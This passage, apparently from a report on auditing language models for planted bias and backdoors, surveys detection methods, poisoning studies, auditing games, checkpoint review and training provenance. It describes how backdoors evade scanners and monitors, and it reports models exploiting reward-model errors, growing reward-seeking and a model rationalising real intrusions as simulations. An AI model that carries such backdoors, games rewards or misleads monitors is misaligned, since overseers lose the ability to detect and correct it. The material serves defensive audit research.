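White-box access also lets auditors retrain a model. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison and 44% for the best of the other internal tools. Sheshadri and colleagues later found a fault in some of their test models, retrained them and reran their experiments. Their own best tool then scored 58.0%, so it is unclear whether the add-on performs better.

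The second reading seems stronger on whether auditors should have access, because better tools will be useless to auditors who can't apply them. But the first is right that auditors shouldn't expect today's tools to find a hidden bias unaided. It makes sense to start with many varied prompts, then use the model's internals to follow up specific leads. AuditBench also doesn't bear on the part of Casper and colleagues' argument about training records, because its investigator had none.

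### Comparing two versions of a model

An auditor who has an earlier checkpoint can ask a narrower question: what did the training in between change? Part of the answer is in the weights, which form large tables of numbers called matrices. For one of these matrices, the change is:

Δ*W* = *W*(after) − *W*(before) = Σ σᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ

The right-hand side splits the change into parts. In each part, *v*ᵢ is a pattern the changed weights respond to, *u*ᵢ is what they add to the model's activations when the pattern occurs, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) converts the *u*ᵢ with the largest σᵢ into ranked lists of words. If training taught a model to bring up whales in response to a secret cue, "whale" should be near the top of one of these lists.

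They tried this and several other comparisons on 12 versions of a model with 4 billion weights, covering five kinds of backdoor. Half of the versions were trained to leave fewer traces on ordinary text. The best method ranked a telling word among its top ten for 11 of the 12. One backdoor was close to an injected bias, since it made the model take a negative view of Elon Musk whenever a prompt was about him. Its telling words included "reckless" and "failures", which would alert an auditor to a hostile slant but not to its target.

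The researchers knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to pick them out of a list. For the whale model, the entries after "whale" were "the" and "for". Comparing the two versions' output probabilities on ordinary text also put "whale" first and requires only grey-box access. This comparison stopped working on the version of the whale model trained to leave fewer traces.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also checked for false alarms with control models, which were trained on the same prompts but with normal answers. For a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, the comparison brought up words associated with refusing, but in one version the control model produced those words just as strongly. The words were therefore a sign that training had affected refusals, not evidence of a backdoor. No method withstood every attempt to evade it.

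Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, and does so without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token in the vocabulary. On its own this measurement is nearly useless, because it gives similar rankings for unrelated, harmless changes to the same model. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean versions:

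*z* = (score in the suspect − average score in clean versions) / standard deviation in clean versions

The token with the highest *z* was part of the real trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. But attackers who knew the method could reduce its success to zero, in one case without weakening the backdoor. The backdoor also works largely without the weight changes the method detects. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

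*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that works without the suspect model's exact earlier checkpoint. The auditor retrains a trusted model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts don't include the trigger, the retrained model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on prompts covering a wide range of subjects and looks at where their activations still differ.

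One of the researchers' test models favoured redistribution only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed, and scored the ranking from 0 to 1 by how close the relevant groups came to the top. The ranking scored about 0.63, compared with 0.31 for a random order. For the first ten groups, which an auditor would read first, the ranking scored 0.32 and a random order scored 0.02. The researchers had made sure the pool included some prompts close to the triggers, which an auditor with no suspicions might not think to do.

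Most of these test models had undergone one narrow change. In a commercial model, a planted slant could be hard to pick out among the many other effects of post-training. Auditors can reduce this problem by comparing checkpoints from just before and after a single stage of training, if the developer kept them and is willing to share them.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a backdoor scanner, developed by Bullwinkel and colleagues, that doesn't require an earlier version of the model or any knowledge of the trigger. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it generate text under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce some of those backdoor examples, including the trigger.

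The scanner then looks for strings that keep recurring in this output and adds each one to a few ordinary prompts. It checks whether the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, whether the model's output becomes unusually predictable, and whether its answer moves far from the one it would otherwise give. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten most suspicious strings actually changes the model's behaviour. Part of a trigger is often enough. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

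The researchers tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger produced a fixed phrase, and the scanner caught 36 of them (87.8%). The other six wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner caught five. In one of these, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Most misses happened because the scanner failed to extract the trigger from the leaked text or to rank it among the top ten candidates. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

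The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model available only through a company's service. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several. It works best when a fixed trigger produces a fixed response, but an injected bias may have neither. For example, a model that speaks well of its owner whenever the owner comes up is responding to a subject, and its wording varies. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoored model of their own, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the planted examples. The scanner's final check also uses separate scores for fixed phrases and insecure code, so someone looking for a political slant would have to design a new score.

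### A theoretical limit

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who builds certain kinds of neural network can plant backdoors that no efficient examination of the finished network can detect. Even with better tools, therefore, an auditor can't promise that examining the weights alone will find every backdoor.

The result may not apply to every way of planting a backdoor. Khilar points out that this proof and later ones like it assume the attacker constructs the weights directly. An employee who secretly adds slanted examples to the training data has less control, because the model has to learn the behaviour from them. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that an examiner with the weights could reconstruct any trigger a model can learn this way. Practical methods are far from achieving that, as Khilar's own failures against prepared attackers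 show.

An auditor who also sees the training process may find the planted examples in the data, the code that altered the weights in a script, or a message discussing the plan, all without having to detect the backdoor in the finished network. But to rule out a backdoor this way, the auditor would have to account for everything that determined the weights, including the random numbers used in training, and confirm that the result is the model users receive. A single unrecorded change could be enough to plant a backdoor. The proof is much less of an obstacle to finding a slant that appears in everyday answers, because an auditor can find that by asking the model questions.

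## Inspecting training data, rewards and intermediate versions

The investigators in AuditBench had no training records. In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, three teams of auditors who had some of the training data succeeded, while a fourth team that had none failed.

### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe a game in which one group of researchers prepared a model with a known defect and four teams looked for it without knowing what it was. The defect was a hidden objective, a goal that the model appeared to pursue in many different settings but generally didn't disclose when asked. The model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, did whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, even if users wouldn't want it. Its training data included documents that attributed 52 invented errors to reward models, such as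 scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor.

To win, a team had to explain why the model ended its poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and list more than 90% of the invented errors. Team 4 could only send the model questions, while the other three teams received the model's weights and three sets of training data: 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text, about 70,000 example conversations and about 10,000 answers from reinforcement learning. About one in 10,000 pretraining sequences discussed the errors.

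| Team | Access | Hours until it found the documents | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data, with sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data, with sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, without sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Questions only | Never, after more than 14 | More than 70 |

The 90-minute result came from one researcher, who looked at which features were active when the model read a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors". One feature responded to text about errors in reward models and led the researcher straight to the documents. Marks and colleagues had planned only one team with autoencoders, but split it in two after this result. Team 1 exists because of that earlier success, so it doesn't count as an independent one.

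Teams 3 and 4 make a better comparison. Team 3 had the weights but in practice only questioned the model, as Team 4 did. Team 3 supplied the opening words of the model's answers, and the model repeatedly mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when a search for the name of an invented person turned up one of the documents. This find was partly luck, since the language model that wrote the documents kept reusing certain names, but the planned search would have worked immediately. Team 4's members came from outside Anthropic, so unfamiliarity with the company's models may explain part of the difference.

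Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. It noticed some clues, such as the model rating its own sycophancy at an average of 8.5 on a scale from one to ten. But the team couldn't rule out that somebody had trained the model to do each behaviour separately. With the training data, it could have seen that the example conversations didn't demonstrate all of the behaviours. An auditor investigating a slant also needs the training data, because it can show whether someone taught the slant directly or it developed from something else.

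### How much of this was luck?

After the game, Marks and colleagues found that semantic search could have replaced the autoencoder. In this kind of search, a small model converts each document into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the computer ranks the documents by how close their numbers are to the query's. With the New York researcher's sentence as the query, one of the telling documents ranked 20th. The researcher had inspected almost 200 features to reach the same point. Semantic search doesn't use the audited model, so it can't have extracted anything hidden in the model.

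Autoencoders still had an advantage when the auditor had an example of the behaviour but no idea of the cause. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an omelette recipe that includes chocolate. Searching with the recipe only finds more recipes, but the features active while the model writes it include one about errors in reward models. Keyword searches depended even more on the auditor guessing the right words. Automatically grouping similar documents found nothing useful by itself.

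Marks and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from four teams that differed in size and in how long they worked. The data also made the audit easier than it would normally be, because a small set of documents stated outright what was wrong with the model. These documents sat next to each other in the files, so finding one meant finding several. Training data can teach a slant without stating it. For example, an executive who wanted favourable answers about the company could have staff supply thousands of example answers that were each a little too kind. The teams could also rely on having the relevant data, because the organisers had made sure it was included.

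The game is good evidence that auditors should have training data. It is poor evidence of how often they would succeed with it.

### Testing checkpoints

The game's teams had data but no intermediate versions of the model and no record of the developer's decisions. In July 2026, Apollo Research proposed that outsiders examine all three in what it calls a training-run assessment, which covers how post-training unfolded as well as the resulting model. The proposal addresses only scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want while concealing its intentions or abilities. Most of the same evidence would also help an auditor look for an injected bias.

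Testing checkpoints is the simplest part. An outside auditor can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, but it is more useful to query the checkpoints directly and follow up on odd answers. Neither method requires access to the training data. The auditor does need to read the checkpoints' raw written reasoning, which companies often withhold from customers.

These tests might catch a tendency that appears partway through training but is hidden by the end. Suppose a model starts praising its owner's products in every conversation, and later training limits this to conversations with users who are about to buy something. General questions to the finished model might not reveal the bias, but an ordinary paired-prompt test would detect it in the earlier checkpoint.

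The developer risks a competitor training its own model on a large enough collection of the reasoning. If the developer runs the tests itself, it also has to run an outsider's code on its own systems. Apollo thinks that limits on copying and a scan of the code would deal with most of these risks. Outsiders can test checkpoints while training continues, so their tests needn't delay a release. Delay is the usual complaint about testing a finished model.

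### Inspecting data and rewards

Testing a checkpoint can show that it favours the owner, but not whether training rewarded it for doing so. To find that out, auditors need the material the model learned from. Apollo lists this material roughly from least to most sensitive: the example answers, then the reinforcement-learning tasks and reward models, then the model's recorded attempts at those tasks with their scores. The recorded attempts are the riskiest for the developer to share because interpreting them takes the most knowledge of its methods. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, whose secrets have lost much of their value.

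Inspecting the data also helps auditors tell whether a slant comes from one source, such as a bad file of examples or a faulty reward model, or from slight nudges across hundreds of tasks, none of which looks wrong. Apollo worries that a company's own staff will be under pressure to blame a single source, because removing one is so much easier than correcting hundreds of tasks.

An auditor can test a reward model in much the same way as a chatbot, by giving it two answers that differ only in the company they recommend and comparing their scores. Even small differences matter. In a standard idealised description of reinforcement learning, training changes the odds that a model gives one kind of answer instead of another as follows:

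new odds = old odds × *e*^(Δ/β)

Δ is the difference in score between two otherwise equally good answers, and β is a setting that controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a model recommended its owner's product 10% of the time before training, Δ is 0.2 and β is 0.1. The odds of a recommendation rise by a factor of about 7.4, so the model recommends the product about 45% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this limit, but a gap that looks like noise in the scores could become an obvious bias in the answers. The auditor has to know β as well as the scores, because the same gap would have far less effect if β were 1.

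Even if the reward model is fair, training may still have favoured the owner, because the developer may have used other scorers or chosen one-sided tasks. The auditor should therefore also check whether recorded attempts that favoured the owner scored higher than equally good ones that didn't. This check requires the low-scoring attempts as well as the high-scoring ones. In the auditing game, the teams received only the top-scoring quarter of the reinforcement-learning answers, and nobody could tell from those alone what the reward had penalised.

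### Reviewing the developer's interventions

Developers usually intervene during post-training. When something goes wrong, they may return to an earlier checkpoint, repair a scorer or add new examples. The third part of Apollo's proposal is for the developer to log what its staff noticed each time and what they did about it, then share the log with an outside reviewer.

The log matters because a series of reasonable repairs can make a model's written reasoning misleading. Suppose engineers notice that the reasoning mentions pleasing the company. They add examples with better reasoning, find the problem again, add more examples, and stop when the mentions disappear. The model may no longer favour the company, or it may only have stopped writing about it. Apollo argues that after enough rounds, this process is hard to distinguish from training directly against the reasoning, which would make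 the reasoning useless as evidence. An auditor who didn't know how many rounds there had been might find nothing wrong with the final model or even the complete training data.

Such a log could be the most valuable record for an auditor investigating intent, because it might show that a manager knew about a slant and let training continue. It is also the least risky record for the developer to share, since the developer could remove technical details without losing the sequence of decisions. But the developer writes the log, and an executive who ordered a slant would be unlikely to record it as one. The auditor would have to compare the log with the checkpoints and datasets to look for changes that have no explanation in the log.

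There is also no agreed standard for judging the log's contents. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this repeated correction is acceptable, so an auditor could report that a developer intervened 40 times but would struggle to say whether that was too many.

### Is misbehaviour easier to see during training?

The case for testing checkpoints depends on some misbehaviour being easier to see during training than afterwards. Apollo thinks this is likely for scheming but is "very uncertain". It reasons that a scheming model escapes detection only if it avoids obvious misbehaviour whenever its developers could catch it and people can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. A model partway through training may not yet meet both conditions.

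The evidence is mixed on whether early checkpoints are more informative than late ones. In work with OpenAI, Apollo Research compared an early and a late checkpoint from an experimental reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The late one stated more often that it was in a test. Answers from early checkpoints may therefore be a better guide to ordinary behaviour, though the late checkpoint's statements at least alerted the testers. Apollo also reported in July 2026 that commercial reinforcement learning increases "reward-seeking", the tendency to do whatever a model expects its grader to reward, while visible misbehaviour in leading models is falling. If so, early checkpoints may show the clearest outward signs of the tendency, even though it is weaker at that stage.

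In the auditing game, by contrast, the model exploited the invented errors more often as post-training went on, so the teams would have had fewer oddities to notice in an early checkpoint.

Anthropic's experience suggests that even full access to a training run may not be enough to explain a model's behaviour. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept explaining away strong evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic searched its training data and reinforcement-learning records for the origin of this biased reasoning. It found examples, but they didn't become more common during training, and it couldn't identify a definitive cause.

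The premise matters less for injected bias, because slanted example answers stay in the dataset however well the finished model behaves. Lamerton and Roger's monitor found such examples in training data when questioning the models had failed. Checkpoint tests depend on the premise, though, and would add nothing if someone introduced the slant in the last step.

### Finding 250 documents among 500 million

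Pretraining data is much harder to inspect than the files used in post-training because there is so much more of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to give a simple backdoor to models of very different sizes. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, and the planted documents made up 0.00016% of those tokens. Slanting a model's opinions might take more documents, but 250 is a reasonable number for a hard case.

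Suppose a developer's corpus contains 500 million documents, 250 of them planted. If an auditor reads a random million, the chance of meeting at least one planted document is:

1 − (1 − 1,000,000/500,000,000)²⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

At a minute per document, that would take one person about eight years of full-time work. A 95% chance would require about six million documents. The auditor would also have to recognise the planted document on sight, which is far from certain if it resembles an ordinary opinion column.

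A program could instead scan every document. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of innocent documents, it would still produce about 500,000 false alarms. If it also caught 80% of the planted documents, it would flag 200 of them, or about one in every 2,500 flagged documents. Marks and colleagues judged that a search would have solved their game quickly if one result in seven was relevant, but would not have been good enough if only one in 500 was.

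If a second, more careful filter kept 90% of the planted documents and only 1% of the innocent ones, the auditor would have about 5,200 left to read, of which 180 were planted. One person could read them in a little over two weeks. This estimate is optimistic, because the two filters are likely to make mistakes on the same documents. Both would probably wrongly flag a party's election leaflets, for example.

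Anthropic ran a search of about this size after the break-ins. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including records from reinforcement learning, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. A company can evidently search on this scale, but Anthropic knew what it was looking for, and favouritism leaves no sign as easy to search for as a web address.

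Choosing which transcripts to search was also a problem. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. It relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed the gap while collecting transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator. The text under review can also mislead automated reviewers. One group of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that everything was a simulation. A planted document described in its own text as balanced might get past automated reviewers in the same way.

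### Using checkpoints to narrow the search

Comparing checkpoints can greatly reduce the amount of training data auditors have to inspect. Apollo suggests finding two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, and sharing only the data the model processed between them. This also limits what the developer has to reveal.

Suppose the developer in the example saved checkpoints at regular intervals, dividing the 500 million documents into 100 blocks of 5 million. The auditor tests the middle checkpoint for the slant. If the slant is already there, the cause is in the first half of the documents. Otherwise, it is in the second half. Repeating this about seven times narrows the search to a single block. If all 250 planted documents are in that block, a random sample of 100,000 has a better than 99% chance of including at least one. Without a second filter, scanning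 the block with the same program as before would flag 200 planted documents and about 5,000 others by mistake, so about one in 26 flagged documents would be planted.

The method needs a record of the order in which the model processed the data, and a test that reliably brings out the slant. If the slant appears only in response to a trigger the auditors don't know, every checkpoint would seem normal. The method also works only if the planted documents are bunched together. If they are spread evenly through the corpus, each block has two or three, and no two neighbouring checkpoints differ by much.

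The block in which a behaviour appears may not contain its cause. In the auditing game, the model was trained on the documents about reward models before the stage in which it began to exploit the errors more often. An auditor who compared checkpoints and read only the later stage's data would have found examples of the behaviour but missed the documents that explained it. Searching earlier data again is therefore worthwhile once the auditor knows what the slant is about.

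This approach suits post-training better than pretraining, because post-training has separate stages and much smaller datasets. If a slant is absent from the checkpoint before a stage but present in the one after it, the auditor may have only a few hundred thousand examples to search and a short list of people who worked on them.

### Data that passes inspection

All these searches depend on harmful examples being recognisable, and several studies show that they are not always. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Cloud and colleagues that a model can acquire a trait from text with no visible connection to that trait, although the paper's title suggests that the effect depends on one method of fine-tuning. In the case closest to injected bias, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that data could make models favour a particular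 country or politician despite every data screen the researchers tried. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that data can make a small research model misbehave even after passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses as one of several defences. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), data that has little effect alone can also change a model's behaviour when combined with other, harmless data.

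An auditor who has read the data and found nothing can therefore rule out crude slants, such as a file of answers praising the owner, much more confidently than subtle ones. If the developer can spare the computing power, the auditor can test whether a suspicious dataset matters by having the relevant stage of training repeated with and without it. Training a model on that dataset alone isn't enough, because its effect may depend on the rest of the training data.

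A dataset's origin may reveal more than its contents. If another model wrote the examples, the auditor should ask which model wrote them and what instructions it had, because an order to favour someone would be obvious in the instructions even if the answers showed no sign of it. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining checks on where data came from with audits of the whole dataset and the trained model. Their own audits of trained models found the problem only some of the time.

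Auditors can check where training data came from only if the developer kept records that nobody could alter afterwards. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends that companies track all their training data in a tamper-proof way, partly so that auditors can use the records after training. It suggests that companies may have to start building such systems well before they need them, because they can't record a training run after it has finished.

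## Reviewing the code and proving it is the code that was run

A tamper-proof record of training helps an auditor only if it describes the run that produced the released model. Likewise, an auditor who reads every line of source code may learn little about the model if the company trained it with different code.

### What a reader can find in code

An auditor can search the parts of a pipeline that are ordinary software for hand-written rules. A data filter may contain a list of excluded websites. A settings file gives each source of text a weight, which could make one newspaper's archive appear four times in the training data and a rival's once. A reward function may add points for certain answers. The system prompt is plain text, so the auditor can search it too. The quickest check for favouritism is to search these files for the names of the owner, its rivals and political parties, and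 for the account numbers and web domains that identify them. A program can also load such a list from a separate file or database, so the auditor has to follow those references and ask for whatever they lead to.

For example, in March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought it, Twitter published part of the code that selects posts for users' feeds. The same day, readers found a label called "author_is_elon", according to Sourcegraph's *Liveblog* (2023). Other labels marked Democrats, Republicans and "power users". Musk said he hadn't known about the labels and that dividing people by party made no sense, Fortune (2023) reports.

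A label in the code isn't necessarily a boost, so an auditor has to trace how the program uses it. CSMaP, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, found that Twitter calculated a set of measurements about Musk's experience of the site and passed them to its experimentation platform, which it had used, at least in the past, to decide whether to launch changes. The published label therefore doesn't show that the feed ranked Musk's posts higher. But it could still have helped him indirectly. If engineers dropped every change that reduced his reach, the feed would gradually come to favour him, even without any code written to do so. To check for this, an auditor would need the experiment results and the launch decisions.

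The same release did contain a hand-written rule favoring paying subscribers. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found that the ranking formula multiplied the scores of their posts by between two and four. Twitter's subscription page advertised priority for subscribers' replies but didn't mention this boost for their ordinary posts. Anyone could now read the rule, but the code didn't show how much it increased subscribers' reach. A higher score changes who sees a post, and those people's reactions change its later scores, so the final increase could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold. Only Twitter could know the actual increase, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

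### When the preference moves into the model

Twitter held back the trained models and their data in 2023. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, it also never updated the published code, as Musk had promised it would. In January 2026 the company, by then called X, released code for a redesigned system. xAI, which publishes that code, says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. A neural network based on Grok now predicts how a user will react to each post, and the program ranks posts by this score:

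score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of a reaction)

The newsletter helloai counts 19 reactions in the version of X's algorithm released in May 2026 (*X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*). Fifteen raise a post's score, such as replying or sharing, and four lower it, such as blocking the author. The weights on these reactions work much like a reward function, because anyone who can read them can calculate what the company wants to encourage. In 2023 a reply that the author engaged with had a weight of +75 and a report about −369, so one expected report cancelled out roughly five such replies. But the formula doesn't reveal which posts the network expects people to reply to or report, because the network learned that from users' behaviour.

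Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz-HBI, a media research institute in Hamburg, argues that any slant is now inside the network. In his view, a model trained to maximise attention learns that anger attracts it, so Musk no longer has to tell programmers to write his views into the code. That is plausible, but he inferred it from the system's design and from how people behave on the site, without testing the network X uses. He also says the earlier code directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts, a stronger claim than CSMaP's. If the slant is a by-product of maximising attention, it counts as injected bias only if someone chose that goal for its political effect.

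The code X released in May contained no special label for Musk, but that proves little, because X withheld the numerical weights and supplied only a four-layer demonstration network, smaller than the one it uses in production. In August X published much more, including the weights and the filters for posts that break its rules, and the codebase grew to between 10 and 15 times its previous size, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said outsiders could run some of the systems. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that the stated aim was to let people audit the ranking code, and that some unnamed researchers had seen it beforehand.

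An auditor with a working copy of the production network could run a paired test by submitting the same post twice, once with Musk as the author and once with an account of similar size, and comparing the scores. A higher score for Musk's version would show that the network favors his posts, though perhaps only because users react more to them. Slashdot readers debated a similar question about research that found a 138% rise in views of Musk's posts after he endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. Some took the rise as evidence of a changed algorithm, while others pointed out that the endorsement was huge news. Dated copies of the code and the network from before and after the endorsement would do much to settle the question.

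Several of the same readers asked how anyone could know that X runs the code it published. In July, Musk had promised to release the entire codebase and invite outside reviewers to confirm that it matches the running system. The August release covered ranking and filtering, and there is no public sign yet that reviewers have made the comparison.

### Huawei's code and Britain's networks

The British government spent years on this problem with Huawei, the Chinese company whose equipment carried much of the country's phone traffic. Huawei owned a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where cleared staff examined its source code for security risks. An oversight board reported on the centre's work to the National Security Adviser and had produced five annual reports by March 2019, the fifth being the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (HCSEC Oversight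 Board, 2019).

Telecoms equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source code. To check that the installed binary came from that source, auditors can compile the source again and compare the two files bit by bit. This works only if the same source always produces the same binary. A compiler may insert the date or a folder name, for example, so the files can differ even if nobody has tampered with them.

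Huawei couldn't pass this test. Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware* quotes the HCSEC Oversight Board's warning that the company was unable to "repeatably build a product to a consistent binary", which limited any assurance the board could give. According to Capacity Media, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted repeatable builds for every Huawei product in the country, so that the evaluation centre could routinely show that installed software matched the source code the centre held. In its report on 2020, the board recorded considerable progress on matching binaries to source, but no overall improvement towards the engineering quality the government expected (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2021).

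The centre's reading of the source code was useful. It found, for instance, that Huawei had too little control over security-critical components from other suppliers, which was worrying whichever binary was installed. But finding no problems in a section of the code gave little assurance about the equipment while nobody could show that the equipment ran that code.

Training turns code and data into a model, roughly as compiling turns source code into the software a phone mast runs. An auditor needs evidence that the model came from the code and data they reviewed, which is called provenance. Repeating the training run to check can cost millions of dollars, and even a faithful repeat rarely produces exactly the same weights.

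### Committing to a record

To establish provenance, the developer first has to ensure that it can't change its records later without being detected. It can do this by publishing hashes, the digital fingerprints that secure enclaves also use. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The developer can therefore commit to a document without showing it to anyone. When it gives the document to an auditor months later, the auditor recalculates the hash and checks whether it matches the published one.

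The developer needs to hash the training documents, code, settings and checkpoints, and should publish the hashes as the run proceeds. A hash published after an auditor asks for the files shows only that nobody has changed them since the request.

The random seed also matters. The program uses this number to generate the network's initial weights and the order of the training documents. Suppose a company trains a model on slanted data and wants to fake an innocent training history that ends in the same weights. If it can choose the initial weights freely, it can start the fake history very close to the finished model, so that almost any innocent data seems to lead there. It can also design or reorder documents so that each batch pushes the weights in the direction it wants.

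Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, prevent both tricks by calculating the seed from the data:

seed = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₙ) ∘ *r*)

*H* is the hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the training documents, and ∘ means joining the hashes end to end. The developer picks *r*, a random number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public formula turns the seed into the initial weights and the document order. Swapping a single document changes both completely, so they no longer fit the real checkpoints. A forger also can't design a document to push the weights in a chosen direction, because the weights when the model trains on it depend on the finished dataset. Choi and colleagues give reasons to think forgery is infeasible under these rules but don't claim to have proved it.

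### Replaying parts of the run

Repeating the whole run would be the most thorough check, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined. *Proof-of-learning*, a method that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, repeats only parts of it. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes the method, the developer hands over its checkpoints, a list of the data used to reach each one, and extra information such as the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. With the commitments in place, the check goes as follows:

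1. The auditor recalculates the hashes and confirms that they match the ones the developer published.
2. The auditor derives the seed from the data and confirms that it produces the recorded initial weights and document order.
3. The auditor picks segments of the run at random. A segment is the training between one checkpoint and the next. The developer mustn't be able to predict the choice.
4. For each segment, the auditor loads the first checkpoint, trains it on the recorded documents with the recorded settings, and obtains a new version of the second.
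5. The auditor compares the new version with the recorded one.

Let *W*₀ be the checkpoint at the start of a segment, *W*₁ the recorded checkpoint at the end and *W*′ the auditor's version of it. The auditor accepts the segment if this error is below a chosen tolerance:

error = distance(*W*′, *W*₁) / average of distance(*W*′, *W*₀) and distance(*W*₁, *W*₀)

If the weights moved 10 units during the segment and the two end points are 0.2 units apart, for instance, the error is 2%.

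The number of replays follows the same arithmetic as the search for rare triggers. If the developer altered 1% of the segments, the chance of catching at least one in *n* random replays is about:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

About 300 replays give a 95% chance. If the run has 10,000 segments, the auditor repeats 3% of the training, which would cost roughly $80,000 for a run like the one Ettinger and colleagues priced at $2.75 million. With only 1,000 segments, the auditor would have to repeat about a quarter of the run to get the same chance. Frequent checkpoints therefore make auditing cheaper, but they take up storage. For a model with 32 billion weights, a checkpoint that uses 12 bytes per weight to store the weights and the optimizer's state takes up 384 gigabytes, and 10,000 of them take up nearly four petabytes.

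Replaying random segments is much less likely to catch a small alteration. If the developer changed one segment out of 1,000, the auditor would have to replay 950 of them for a 95% chance of catching it. Since a slant may need very little training, the auditor also needs a way to pick out suspicious segments.

### Why two honest runs differ

Computers round most calculations with fractions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100 million. Subtracting 100 million from 100 million first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run and from one type of chip to another. Each training step builds on the last, so the small differences grow.

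Replaying short segments limits this growth, because every replay restarts from a recorded checkpoint. To set the tolerance, Choi and colleagues retrained the same honest segments several times and measured how much the results differed. The auditor will accuse honest developers if the tolerance is too tight, and a dishonest developer can hide a change within it if it is too loose. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small changes to the weights and that such a change could insert a backdoor.

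Another approach is to remove the differences. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the developer calculates more precisely than necessary, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded those near a rounding boundary. An auditor who follows this record can reproduce the run exactly, even on a different type of Nvidia chip. The method worked on an image-recognition network with 23 million weights and on GPT-2, with 117 million. Because the match is exact, the auditor doesn't have to allow a margin of error that could conceal a change to the training, but the check still covers only the segments the auditor replays.

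### Proof of training data

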